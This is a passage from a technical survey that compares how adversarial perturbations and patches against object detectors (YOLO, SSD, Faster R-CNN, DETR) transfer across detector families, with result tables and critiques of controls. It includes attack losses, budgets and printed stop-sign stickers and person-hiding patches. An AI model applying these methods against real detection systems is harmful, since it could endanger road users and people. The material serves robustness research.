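Chow and colleagues tested whether an RPN filters out perturbations crafted on one-stage detectors. They crafted perturbations on two YOLOv3s, two SSDs and one Faster R-CNN, and tested each one on all five detectors. Faster R-CNN was one of the easier detectors to fool, but perturbations crafted on it transferred much less well than those crafted on any other detector.

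### The TOG attack

DAG, RAP and UEA need proposals to craft a perturbation, so none of them can use SSD or YOLO as a source. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack without this restriction. Targeted Objectness Gradient (TOG) needs only the detector's own training loss, which for YOLOv3 is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prob}}$$

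The first term is low when the boxes responsible for an object have objectness near 1, and the second is low when all other boxes have objectness near 0. The third measures the error in each box's position and size, and the fourth the error in its class scores. The two λs weight the second and third terms.

TOG uses PGD to raise this loss. It treats the objects the detector finds in the clean image as ground truth, so the attacker needs no labels. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the L∞ budget is 0.031, or 8 on the 0–255 scale. TOG takes 10 steps of 0.008, or about 2 on that scale.

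Raising the whole loss can make a detector miss real objects or report false ones. In Chow and colleagues' four example images, the attacked Faster R-CNN reported false objects in three and found nothing in the fourth. The transfer measurements use this version of TOG, which Chow and colleagues call untargeted. Other variants aim for a single effect, which is to make objects vanish, fabricate false ones, or mislabel real ones as the class the detector ranks either second or last.

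### Twenty source–target pairs

All five detectors learned from the same 16,551 PASCAL VOC images, which removes one common confound. The two YOLOv3s share a 416×416 input but have different backbones, Darknet-53 and the smaller MobileNetV1. SSD300, SSD512 and Faster R-CNN all have VGG-16 backbones, with inputs of 300×300, 512×512 and 600×600. The table gives mAP on 4,952 test images, with the relative drop in brackets:

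| Perturbation from | YOLOv3, Darknet | YOLOv3, MobileNet | SSD300 | SSD512 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.43 | 71.84 | 76.11 | 79.83 | 67.37 |
| TOG, YOLOv3 Darknet | 0.56 (99%) | 60.13 (16%) | 72.70 (4%) | 73.86 (7%) | 55.57 (18%) |
| TOG, YOLOv3 MobileNet | 74.62 (11%) | 0.43 (99%) | 73.27 (4%) | 75.27 (6%) | 59.1 (12%) |
| TOG, SSD300 | 56.87 (32%) | 42.85 (40%) | 0.86 (99%) | 38.79 (51%) | 50.36 (25%) |
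| TOG, SSD512 | 56.21 (33%) | 46.00 (36%) | 58.00 (24%) | 0.74 (99%) | 35.98 (47%) |
| TOG, Faster R-CNN | 79.47 (5%) | 68.60 (5%) | 75.80 (0.4%) | 78.09 (2%) | 2.64 (96%) |
| UEA, Faster R-CNN | 51.92 (38%) | 31.88 (56%) | 47.08 (38%) | 47.66 (40%) | 18.07 (73%) |
| RAP, Faster R-CNN | 81.80 (2%) | 69.45 (3%) | 75.77 (0.4%) | 76.84 (4%) | 4.78 (93%) |
| DAG, Faster R-CNN | 81.21 (3%) | 70.37 (2%) | 75.15 (1%) | 78.38 (2%) | 3.56 (95%) |

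TOG removed at least 96% of the source detector's mAP in every case, so a weak attack can't explain a small drop on another detector.

The TOG rows give little support to the idea that region proposals filter out perturbations. Perturbations from three of the four one-stage sources (both YOLOv3s and SSD512) removed a larger percentage of Faster R-CNN's mAP than of any other target's, although the margin for the YOLOv3s was under two percentage points. SSD300's perturbations hurt Faster R-CNN least, but if the RPN had blocked them, it should also have blocked those from SSD512, which removed 47% of Faster R-CNN's mAP and only 24% of SSD300's.

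A shared backbone doesn't guarantee transfer either. Perturbations from Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300 only from 76.11 to 75.80 and SSD512 from 79.83 to 78.09, although all three detectors use VGG-16. Perturbations from SSD512, however, lowered Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 35.98. Similarity is symmetric, so it alone can't explain the difference between this 47% drop and the 2% drop in the opposite direction. The rest of the table suggests that Faster R-CNN is a poor source rather than that SSD512 is a hard target, since Faster R-CNN's perturbations barely affected any other detector, while SSD300's lowered SSD512 by 51%.

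How well an attack transferred depended more on the source detector than on whether the source and target belonged to the same family. Perturbations generated on Darknet YOLOv3 lowered MobileNet YOLOv3's score from 71.84 to 60.13, a drop of 16%. Those generated on SSD300 lowered it to 42.85, a drop of 40%, even though SSD300 has a different head, backbone and input size. Perturbations also transferred between the two SSDs in both directions, but those from SSD512 did more damage to both YOLOv3s and Faster R-CNN than to SSD300.

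SSD300's perturbations removed an average of 37% of mAP from the other four detectors, and SSD512's removed 35%. The averages for Darknet YOLOv3, MobileNet YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN were 11%, 8% and 3%. Chow and colleagues point out SSD's strength as a source but don't explain it. SSD's VGG-16 backbone might put it ahead of YOLOv3, since VGG-16 was a better source than ResNet-50 in the TransRPN experiments. The backbone wouldn't explain SSD's lead over Faster R-CNN, which also uses VGG-16. Li and colleagues suggest that attacks on final predictions overfit to the source's RPN, which might be why Faster R-CNN comes last. The RPN would then make Faster R-CNN a worse source but not a harder target. Overfitting to the RPN wouldn't explain why YOLOv3, which has no RPN, is also a much weaker source than SSD.

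The experiment used only one trained copy of each detector, so some of these differences may be specific to those weights. It also had no random-noise control. In the TransRPN tests, noise alone reduced mAP by 2% to 5%, so the perturbations generated on Faster R-CNN may have affected the other detectors no more than noise would.

A fall in mAP also doesn't show whether an attack kept its intended effect when it transferred. In one example image, the same perturbation made SSD300 mislabel a person and a bicycle as buses but made SSD512 report false objects.

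### The effect of input size

Faster R-CNN has the largest input size of the five detectors, so its perturbations have to be scaled down to fit any of the others. This could partly explain why they transfer poorly.

Researchers already knew that small changes of scale can break an attack. For image classifiers, *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports that enlarging an image by one pixel, from 330×330 to 331×331, destroyed transfer. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (Gurbaxani and Mishra, 2018) attributes the failure of classifier perturbations on detectors to scaling and changes in lighting.

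*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) isolates the effect of scale by running one segmentation network, DeepLab v2, at several input scales. At half scale, the network kept 18% of its accuracy under an iterative attack crafted at that scale, but 97% under the same attack crafted at full scale. A perturbation crafted at several scales at once left it with 20%.

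Chow and colleagues ran a similar control on Faster R-CNN, which accepts images of different sizes. They crafted perturbations at one size, resized the altered images and tested the same detector on them. TOG, RAP and DAG worked at 600 pixels and UEA at 300:

| Attack | 300 pixels | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.33 | 67.85 | 68.00 | 67.37 | 67.91 | 67.76 |
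| TOG | 50.15 (23%) | 29.50 (57%) | 15.07 (78%) | 2.64 (96%) | 6.84 (90%) | 3.86 (94%) |
| UEA | 3.86 (94%) | 11.88 (82%) | 18.61 (73%) | 18.07 (73%) | 16.32 (76%) | 17.34 (74%) |
| RAP | 58.45 (11%) | 54.32 (20%) | 56.96 (16%) | 4.78 (93%) | 53.21 (22%) | 50.12 (26%) |
| DAG | 62.89 (4%) | 59.82 (12%) | 46.58 (32%) | 2.84 (96%) | 30.96 (54%) | 13.75 (80%) |

If resizing were the only obstacle, TOG perturbations from Faster R-CNN should remove about 23% of SSD300's mAP and at least 78% of SSD512's, but they removed only 0.4% and 2%. As a rough estimate, resizing could explain three quarters of the gap between Faster R-CNN's own 96% drop and SSD300's 0.4% drop, but only about a fifth of the gap for SSD512. It also leaves most of the failure to transfer to YOLOv3 unexplained, because Faster R-CNN still lost 57% of its mAP at 400 pixels, close to YOLOv3's 416, while the YOLOv3 models lost 5%.

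These estimates may be too low. Chow and colleagues resized the images with nearest-neighbour interpolation, which copies single pixels instead of blending several, because they found it preserved perturbations better. A detector that blends pixels when it shrinks an image would probably remove more of the perturbation.

Enlarging an image weakens a perturbation less than shrinking the image does, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the fine detail that shrinking removes. They found the same pattern on YOLOv3 with perturbations crafted at 416 pixels. These removed 69% of the Darknet version's mAP at 352 pixels and 85% at 480 pixels. For the MobileNet version, they removed 52% and 74%.

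In seven of the nine pairs of detectors with different input sizes, perturbations did more relative damage when transferred from the smaller input to the larger one. The two exceptions pair SSD512 with the YOLOv3s. SSD512's perturbations removed about a third of each YOLOv3's mAP, even though they had to be shrunk, while the YOLOv3s' perturbations removed only 6% to 7% of SSD512's mAP. Input size therefore can't account for all of SSD's strength as a source. It also can't explain why SSD512's perturbations damage Faster R-CNN so much more than Faster R-CNN's damage SSD512, since shrinking from 600 to 500 pixels reduces TOG's effect by only about a fifth.

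Resizing can also weaken attacks on newer detectors and attacks with visible perturbations. Winter and colleagues tested DETR, which scores 80.3 mAP on clean images in their benchmark, against AFOG, an attack for transformer-based detectors that Yahn (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. AFOG resizes the image before it computes the perturbation. With a perturbation budget of 30 on the 0–255 scale, AFOG lowered DETR's mAP to 13.23, but mAP recovered to 66.56 when Winter and colleagues resized each altered image back to its original dimensions. This reduced the relative drop from 84% to 17%, even though the attacker had full access to DETR. *Area is all you need* (2023) describes a visible adversarial pattern that survived image compression but not resizing.

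### DAG, RAP and UEA in the same test

DAG and RAP removed at most 4% of mAP from any detector other than their source, Faster R-CNN. Even on Faster R-CNN, both attacks depend heavily on image size. RAP lost most of its effect at every size except the original, and the share of mAP that DAG removed fell from 96% at 600 pixels to 32% at 500. Their poor transfer to SSD and YOLO is therefore weak evidence about the role of region proposals. Resizing can't be the whole reason for the poor transfer, though, because DAG still removed 32% of Faster R-CNN's mAP at 500 pixels, but only 2% of SSD512's.

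UEA transferred much better and cut the one-stage detectors' mAP by 38% to 56%. Chow and colleagues attribute this to UEA's heavier distortion. On a structural similarity measure where 1 means an identical image, UEA's images scored 0.652 and TOG's 0.862 on the same detector.

Distortion is probably only part of the explanation. Measured by L2 distance, which reflects the overall change to an image, TOG's perturbations on Faster R-CNN were roughly 30 times as large as DAG's but transferred hardly any better. UEA's L2 distance was only about three times TOG's. That ratio may be too high, because Chow and colleagues' version of the measure gives larger values for smaller images, and UEA works at 300 pixels.

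UEA's small working size helps it in this comparison, because none of the five detectors has to shrink its images. TOG perturbations from SSD300 have the same advantage, and their largest pixel change is less than a tenth of UEA's. They removed 32% from Darknet YOLOv3, compared with UEA's 38%, and did more damage than UEA to SSD512. UEA was clearly stronger on MobileNet YOLOv3, where it removed 56% and TOG removed 40%. UEA's transfer could therefore come partly from its working size and partly from its loss on the backbone's features, but Chow and colleagues didn't vary these separately.

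The results for UEA on SSD300 also differ between papers. Wei and colleagues reported a 71% drop, while Chow and colleagues measured 38%. Their Faster R-CNN results were close, at 93% for Wei and colleagues and 94% for Chow and colleagues, who used 300-pixel input. The two teams' SSD300s may have had different weights. Image size is an unlikely reason for the gap, since UEA's images and SSD300's input are both 300 pixels wide.

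### Other implementations and versions of YOLO

The comparison lacks a same-family baseline in which the detector's design stays fixed and only the trained copy changes. Winter and colleagues later supplied something close to one. They applied TOG to the YOLOv3 from the original TOG code, then tested the images on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, an open-source library of detectors. The table gives mAP on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set:

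| TOG variant | YOLOv3 from the TOG code | YOLOv3 from MMDetection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.72 | 75.84 |
| Untargeted | 1.88 (98%) | 59.47 (22%) |
| Fabrication | 37.09 (53%) | 68.15 (10%) |
| Vanishing | 17.22 (78%) | 66.87 (12%) |
| Mislabelling, second-ranked class | 20.53 (74%) | 70.24 (7%) |
| Mislabelling, last-ranked class | 16.44 (79%) | 69.68 (8%) |

Even the untargeted attack, which transferred best, removed only 22% from a detector with nominally the same design. This makes the 16% drop from Darknet YOLOv3 to MobileNet YOLOv3 seem less surprising. Changing the backbone may have weakened the attack little more than changing only the weights and code would have.

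In Chow and colleagues' test, perturbations generated on SSD removed 32% to 33% of Darknet YOLOv3's mAP, about 10 points more than a YOLOv3 perturbation removed from the second YOLOv3 in this comparison. The two experiments used different trained detectors, so the gap is only suggestive. The YOLOv3 implementations may also differ in training data, input size or preprocessing, and Winter and colleagues didn't separate these causes.

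Winter and colleagues left TOG out of their main benchmark because of this poor transfer. They also note that the original paper examined transfer only qualitatively. For transfer, *TOG* does show only example images marked as successes or failures, but Chow and colleagues' follow-up paper contains the full table of scores.

Transfer between successive versions of YOLO is also weak. In *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025) trained a large and a small variant of YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 to detect ships. They used three datasets and every combination of them, which gave 42 trained detectors. They then attacked each detector with perturbations from all 42, making 1,764 attacks, of which 42 were white-box. The budget, step size and number of steps matched those in *TOG*. They call their attack "fabrication", but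 their formula is the same as the one for Chow and colleagues' untargeted attack.

The average relative drop was 8.6% when the source was YOLOv3-tiny and about 11% when it was the large YOLOv5 or YOLOv8. These averages include the white-box attacks, so transfer alone was probably weaker. All 42 detectors were trained on images resized to 640×640 pixels, so mismatched input sizes probably do not explain the weak transfer. *Area is all you need* also reports poor transfer between versions of one architecture and none between different architectures.

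Shared training images mattered more than the YOLO version. Attacks made with source models trained on a single dataset removed 6% to 13% of mAP on average, depending on the dataset. When Manasut and colleagues kept only targets that had seen none of the same ship images, the range fell to 2% to 7%. For those targets, they found no significant difference between the YOLO models as sources, even though YOLOv8 is anchor-free and the other two versions use anchors.

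With shared images, YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 were the best sources. But the 1,764 attacks reuse the same 42 detectors, so they aren't independent, and the significance tests probably make small differences look more certain than they are. The "no shared images" group isn't fully separate either, because all 42 detectors started from weights trained on COCO.

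## Patches and physical objects tested across detector families

Most of the perturbations discussed so far were faint, worked on only one image, and lost much of their effect when the image was resized. Patches are visible, and attackers usually train a single patch on thousands of photographs at many sizes and angles, so it has to work after resizing. Patches also transfer between families much better than TOG or DAG did. However, a patch hides part of the object, and a detector may miss a half-covered person whatever pattern is on the patch. To separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of hiding part of the object, researchers need to test a plain or random control patch of the same size in the same place.

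### Suppressing every candidate box

Wu and colleagues trained patches to hide people from YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 backbones. R50-C4 runs its RPN on a single feature map, while R50-FPN runs it on several maps of different resolutions.

They used 10,000 COCO photographs of people. At each training step, the detector finds the people in a batch of photographs, and a rendering function pastes the patch over each of them with random changes in brightness, contrast, angle and position. An optimizer then adjusts the patch to lower this loss:

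$$L_{\text{obj}}(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_{i} \max\left\{ S_i(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\ 0 \right\}^2$$

P is the patch, I is a photograph, θ stands for the random changes, and R_θ(I, P) is the photograph with the patches pasted in. S_i is the score of the i-th candidate box, and a positive score counts as a detection. For the YOLO detectors, S_i is the score for "person". For Faster R-CNN, it is the RPN's objectness score, so these patches attack only the RPN, not the second-stage classifier.

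The loss sums over every candidate i because NMS would output any overlapping box that kept a high score. Squaring gives the highest scores the most weight, and the cut-off at −1 stops the optimizer from further lowering the scores of boxes that the detector would already discard.

*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) handles the same problem differently, with a loss that contains only the highest score in the image. Once the patch suppresses the box with that score, another box has the highest score, and the optimizer works to lower that one.

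Wu and colleagues think detectors are harder to fool than classifiers partly because they predict many overlapping boxes. If this redundancy were the main protection, DETR should be the easiest detector to hide from, because it makes only 100 predictions and learns to avoid duplicates.

### Faster R-CNN and YOLO patches against a grey control

The table gives AP for people, with the relative drop in brackets. The last column is a YOLOv3 that Wu and colleagues retrained from scratch:

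| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOv3, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 | 74.5 |
| Random pixels | 53.0 (33%) | 59.8 (27%) | 52.0 (18%) | 70.0 (14%) | 63.5 (15%) |
| Plain grey | 45.9 (42%) | 50.0 (39%) | 48.0 (25%) | 65.6 (20%) | 57.5 (23%) |
| From R50-C4 | 24.5 (69%) | 31.4 (62%) | 37.9 (40%) | 57.6 (29%) | 48.3 (35%) |
| From R50-FPN | 20.9 (73%) | 23.5 (71%) | 22.6 (64%) | 40.2 (51%) | 40.3 (46%) |
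| From YOLOv2 | 21.1 (73%) | 21.5 (74%) | 10.7 (83%) | 18.1 (78%) | 25.7 (66%) |
| From YOLOv3 | 28.3 (64%) | 31.5 (62%) | 20.0 (69%) | 17.8 (78%) | 36.1 (52%) |

Wu and colleagues conclude that YOLO patches transfer well to Faster R-CNN but that Faster R-CNN patches are not very effective against YOLO. The YOLOv2 patch lowers R50-FPN to 21.5, compared with 23.5 for R50-FPN's own patch. The R50-C4 patch leaves YOLOv3 at 57.6.

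Much of this asymmetry comes from covering. A plain grey patch costs R50-FPN 32 points and YOLOv3 only 16. Of the 24 points that YOLOv3 loses to the R50-C4 patch, a grey rectangle would have taken 16, which leaves 8 for the pattern. The next table removes the effect of the cover by calculating each drop from the grey score instead of the clean one:

| Patch | R50-C4 | R50-FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
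| From R50-C4 | 47% | 37% | 21% | 12% |
| From R50-FPN | 54% | 53% | 53% | 39% |
| From YOLOv2 | 54% | 57% | 78% | 72% |
| From YOLOv3 | 38% | 37% | 58% | 73% |

Now R50-FPN's patch does about as much damage to YOLOv3 (39%) as YOLOv3's patch does to R50-FPN (37%). R50-FPN and YOLOv2 are also nearly even, at 53% and 57%. The remaining asymmetry comes mostly from the weakness of the R50-C4 patch. That weakness has little to do with detector family, because R50-FPN has the same backbone and two-stage design, and its patch does more damage than the R50-C4 patch to every detector in the table, including R50-C4.

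Training resolution may have weakened both Faster R-CNN patches. Wu and colleagues trained these patches on photographs shrunk to a shorter side of 250 pixels, because this made the attack stronger, but tested Faster R-CNN at 800. They trained and tested the YOLO detectors at 640×640. People therefore appeared much larger when the Faster R-CNN patches were tested on YOLO than in the patches' training images.

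The retrained detectors show how well each patch transfers within its own family. Relative to the grey score, YOLOv3's patch removed 37% from both the retrained YOLOv3 and R50-FPN, so changing the family weakened this patch no more than changing the weights did. The YOLOv2 and R50-C4 patches worked better within their own families. YOLOv2's patch removed 84% from the retrained YOLOv2 and at most 62% from any detector in the other family, while R50-C4's patch removed 51% from the retrained R50-C4 and at most 21% from any detector in the other family. R50-FPN's patch had mixed results, removing 61% from its retrained copy, 73% from a retrained YOLOv2 and 30% from the retrained YOLOv3.

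Grey may not be a neutral control. Bayer and colleagues found that all 28 of their detectors were sensitive to mid-grey patches. They suspect the cause is training, which often uses this grey to pad images and fill gaps between them. Wu and colleagues' results also show grey doing more damage than random pixels on every detector. Measuring from the random patch instead of the grey one makes the patterns look stronger but hardly changes the balance between R50-FPN and YOLOv3. YOLOv3's patch removes 47% from R50-FPN, and R50-FPN's removes 43% from YOLOv3.

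For some objects, covering them causes nearly all of the drop in AP. On PASCAL VOC, a plain grey patch lowered AP for dogs from 84.9 to 7.4. For horses, a patch that Wu and colleagues trained specifically to hide them lowered AP from 84.5 to 27.9, but a plain grey patch lowered it to 22.7. Without the grey control, the trained patch would look like a successful attack.

Training on several detectors at once gave mixed results. A patch trained jointly on YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and a retrained R50-FPN lowered YOLOv3's score only to 29.8, while a patch trained on YOLOv2 alone lowered it to 18.1. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (2024) reports a much larger benefit for a texture that covers a simulated truck. Training on YOLOv3, YOLOv5m and YOLOv8n together lowered AP to 9.7 across one-stage, two-stage and transformer-based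 detectors, less than half the AP with textures trained on single models. All three source models are YOLO detectors, so the attack didn't need a source from each target family.

### Printed posters and shirts

Wu and colleagues also pasted their patches into photographs and tested them on detectors they hadn't used in training, including RetinaNet and the anchor-free FCOS, both with ResNet-50 backbones. All the trained patches substantially lowered these detectors' AP for people. The results appear only in a chart, so the exact relative drops can't be calculated.

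Printing the patches changed which detectors were vulnerable. The team took 630 photographs of people holding the posters at 15 locations, two distances and two heights. R50-FPN, which had lost 74% to the pasted YOLOv2 patch, was the most robust detector against the posters and lost only a little accuracy. FCOS was the most vulnerable, and the YOLOv2 poster fooled it even though no anchor-free detector had been used in training.

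The effect of a poster depends on its specific pattern and orientation. In Wu and colleagues' controls, a white poster and a crop from a Seurat painting covered the same area as the adversarial posters without fooling FCOS, and the YOLOv2 poster did poorly when turned upside down. These results count against their suggestion that FCOS suffered because it scores how central each position is within an object, and a poster covers the centre of a person.

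FCOS was quite robust to the same kind of pattern on shirts. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid their wearers from YOLOv2 about half the time but transferred poorly to other detectors. Since FCOS was the most vulnerable to posters but resistant to shirts, its head can't determine the outcome in both cases.

To find out why physical patches are weaker than digitally pasted ones, Wu and colleagues attached paper patches to printed photographs of people and photographed them again. These "paper dolls" fooled YOLOv2 only slightly more often than the full-size posters did. Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from the camera, through pixelation, compression and image processing, rather than from the movement or shape of real people.

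### Stop signs and the opposite direction of transfer

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, found that attacks crafted on Faster R-CNN transferred better than those crafted on YOLOv3. They printed stickers that cover 20% to 25% of a real stop sign and filmed the sign from distances of up to 25 metres. The Faster R-CNN had a ResNet-101 backbone and the YOLOv3 had Darknet-53. The other targets were SSD, R-FCN and Mask R-CNN, which is a Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines each object. The table gives the share of video frames in which the target missed the sign:

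| Stickers from | Setting | The other source detector | SSD | R-FCN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 98.7% | 90.7% | 91% | 85.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 76.8% | 78% | 72% | 58% |
| YOLOv3 | Indoors | 21% | 71.6% | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| YOLOv3 | Outdoors | 10% | 46% | 19.2% | 9% |

The Faster R-CNN stickers worked at least as well on the one-stage detectors as on the two-stage ones. The YOLOv3 stickers did best on SSD, but this comparison isn't quite fair. Zhao and colleagues tested SSD on shortened clips that ended at about 12.5 metres, because it can't detect even a clean stop sign beyond 15 metres.

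With the grey control, R50-FPN and YOLOv3 are about equal as sources, which removes part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues. The large gap in the stop-sign experiment still needs explaining. Source strength might explain the outdoor results, since in a separate outdoor test the Faster R-CNN stickers fooled Faster R-CNN in 67% of frames, while the YOLOv3 stickers fooled YOLOv3 in 53%. Indoors, the YOLOv3 stickers were the stronger ones against their own source, at 92% compared with 75%, yet the Faster R-CNN stickers still transferred better.

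The Faster R-CNN stickers also fooled Faster R-CNN itself in 75% of indoor frames but YOLOv3 in 98.7%, which is odd. The clips probably differed in difficulty. The transfer tests did not include a neutral sticker, so the detectors may have missed the sign in some frames because a quarter of it was covered. The tests also used only one indoor and one outdoor clip for each source detector, and hundreds of consecutive frames of the same sign are far from independent.

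The loss functions also differ. Wu and colleagues lower the RPN's objectness scores when the source is Faster R-CNN. Zhao and colleagues lower the final detection scores, and their full method adds a term that pushes the sign's features in several hidden layers away from their clean values. In YOLOv3 these layers belong to the backbone. The added term resembles the feature losses of UEA and TransRPN, which transferred much better than losses on the RPN's outputs. Zhao and colleagues report that it raised the success rate on YOLOv3 itself from 53% to 60%, but they didn't measure its effect on transfer.

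The ranking of detectors by how easily they are fooled can also reverse when the attacker wants to create a false object instead of hiding a real one. Zhao and colleagues used YOLOv3 to make a poster that detectors mistake for a stop sign. Outdoors, it fooled Mask R-CNN in 56.2% of frames, Faster R-CNN in 48.2%, R-FCN in 47.4% and SSD in only 8.4%. With the hiding stickers from the same source, SSD had been the easiest target and Mask R-CNN the hardest. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes a real sign hard to hide and a false one easy to create.

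That explanation seems the most useful of the four because it doesn't depend on the detector family. A detector that readily reports people may resist every patch designed to hide them, whatever the patch's source. The false-sign poster also avoids the covering problem, since nobody would expect a plain poster to be detected as a stop sign. Its pattern came from a one-stage detector but can fool two-stage detectors in about half of all frames.

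### DETR-style detectors as targets and sources

*Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) tested natural-looking patches made by an image generator on three small YOLO detectors, an SSD and the transformer-based L-DETR. The attack changes the 120 numbers that control the generated picture, checks how the source detector responds, and keeps moving in directions that lower the detector's confidence when detecting people. It needs up to 110,000 queries but no gradients.

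All five detectors take 416×416 images, so differences in input size don't complicate the comparison. The table gives AP for people on INRIA, a set of photographs of pedestrians:

| Patch from | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD-L | L-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 72.4 | 95.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2 (77%) | 50.9 (45%) | 36.0 (62%) | 41.6 (43%) | 77.7 (19%) |
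| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 (69%) | 16.3 (82%) | 36.4 (61%) | 51.9 (28%) | 80.2 (16%) |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 (59%) | 57.7 (38%) | 28.6 (70%) | 59.3 (18%) | 77.1 (19%) |
| SSD-L | 48.7 (51%) | 50.1 (46%) | 46.3 (51%) | 37.2 (49%) | 76.7 (20%) |
| L-DETR | 45.6 (54%) | 44.1 (53%) | 45.8 (51%) | 56.0 (23%) | 57.3 (40%) |

L-DETR is clearly the hardest detector to attack. Patches from the other four detectors remove 16% to 20% of its AP, and even its own patch removes only 40%. But L-DETR's patch transfers well to the YOLO detectors. It removes more than half of each one's AP, and on Tiny-YOLOv4 it is more effective than the patches from the other two YOLO detectors.

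The comparison has no grey patch to show the effect of covering alone. The best substitute is a random search over pixel values, which Lapid and colleagues ran as a rival method. It had little effect even when it targeted the detector under test, reducing performance by 14% to 22% for the YOLO detectors and 7% for SSD-L and L-DETR. Covering therefore seems to account for part of the YOLO detectors' apparent weakness, but L-DETR remains the hardest target after allowing for that effect.

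These results don't fit the argument about overlapping boxes, which implies that a detector with few duplicate predictions should be easy to fool. They also don't prove that L-DETR is robust. Lapid and colleagues ran two gradient-based patch attacks with full access to each detector, using the default settings from the original papers. These removed 62% to 92% from the YOLO detectors but only 9% to 10% from L-DETR. The query-based attack removed 40% from L-DETR with less information, so the gradient attacks were probably a poor fit for that detector. AFOG, a gradient attack designed for transformers, had far more success against DETR with full access.

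Bayer and colleagues tested many more detectors. They used INRIA to train 10 patches on each of 28 real-time models, covering YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR, a faster DETR-style design. They then tested the patches on INRIA and COCO, with noise patches and several shades of grey as controls. The noise patches had almost no effect on INRIA.

In these tests, patches trained on the DETR-style RT-DETR detectors, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred far less well than the rest. Patches from most of the YOLO groups did more damage to RT-DETR than its own patches did. This points to a problem with training patches on RT-DETR rather than a barrier to transfer between the families. RT-DETR resisted patches from YOLOv7 and YOLOv8 better than YOLO-NAS did.

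Within a group of detectors, larger source models also usually produced patches that transferred better. The largest YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models were the best sources and the most resistant targets. Lapid and colleagues used only small, fast models, so their ranking of sources may not hold for larger ones.

YOLOv10 trains one of its two heads to pair each object with a single prediction, as DETR does, and it needs no NMS. Patches trained on YOLOv10 still transfer very well to ordinary YOLO detectors, so one-to-one pairing doesn't stop patches from transferring to other models. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of one-to-one pairing, because the other head uses conventional many-to-one training and Bayer and colleagues attacked both heads at once.

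A more recent comparison found only a small difference between the two designs. Wang, Elhenawy and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of CNN and Vision Transformer Object Detectors*, ran YOLO11m and RT-DETR-50 on APRICOT, a collection of photographs of printed patches. RT-DETR-50 scored 0.17 mAP and YOLO11m scored 0.15. RT-DETR-50 made more correct detections (1,417 against 1,052) but also misclassified more objects (406 against 123). The comparison has no clean scores or neutral patch, so the small lead could simply mean that RT-DETR-50 is the better detector on these photographs.

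### Forty-eight detectors in a driving simulator

In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) come closest to holding the backbone fixed while changing the head. They applied published adversarial textures to vehicles and pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA, then ran 48 detectors on the images. The weather, camera position and lighting were identical for every texture. Most of the detectors have a ResNet-50 backbone, and all were trained on COCO.

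The benchmark takes its textures from earlier papers and doesn't sort them by source detector, so it can't compare transfer within and between families directly. It does show which targets resist a given texture. The table covers vehicles, with mAP at an IoU of 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. ACTIVE is a camouflage pattern that covers the whole vehicle, and the control is a random-noise texture:

| Detector | Family | Backbone | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE |
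|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | ResNet-50 | 77.2 | 37.5 (51%) | 14.1 (82%) |
| Cascade R-CNN | Two-stage | ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 48.3 (40%) | 29.7 (63%) |
| RetinaNet | One-stage, anchors | ResNet-50 | 85.0 | 51.1 (40%) | 34.9 (59%) |
| FoveaBox | Anchor-free | ResNet-50 | 81.4 | 59.7 (27%) | 29.4 (64%) |
| DETR | DETR-style | ResNet-50 | 63.6 | 11.4 (82%) | 4.8 (92%) |
| DAB-DETR | DETR-style | ResNet-50 | 83.8 | 39.1 (53%) | 19.4 (77%) |
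| Deformable DETR | DETR-style | ResNet-50 | 82.7 | 64.2 (22%) | 37.1 (55%) |
| DDQ | DETR-style | ResNet-50 | 80.9 | 55.0 (32%) | 45.7 (44%) |
| FCOS | Anchor-free | ResNeXt-101 | 93.3 | 80.4 (14%) | 67.6 (28%) |
| YOLOX | Anchor-free | CSPNet | 90.8 | 76.6 (16%) | 68.3 (25%) |

Detector family predicts these results poorly. The four DETR-style detectors all use a ResNet-50 backbone and lose 44% to 92% of their mAP, a range that includes every other ResNet-50 detector in the table. The original DETR is the weakest of all, and random noise alone removes 82% of its mAP. Lian and colleagues say DDQ is robust because its attention can draw on the whole image, but the original DETR's attention can too.

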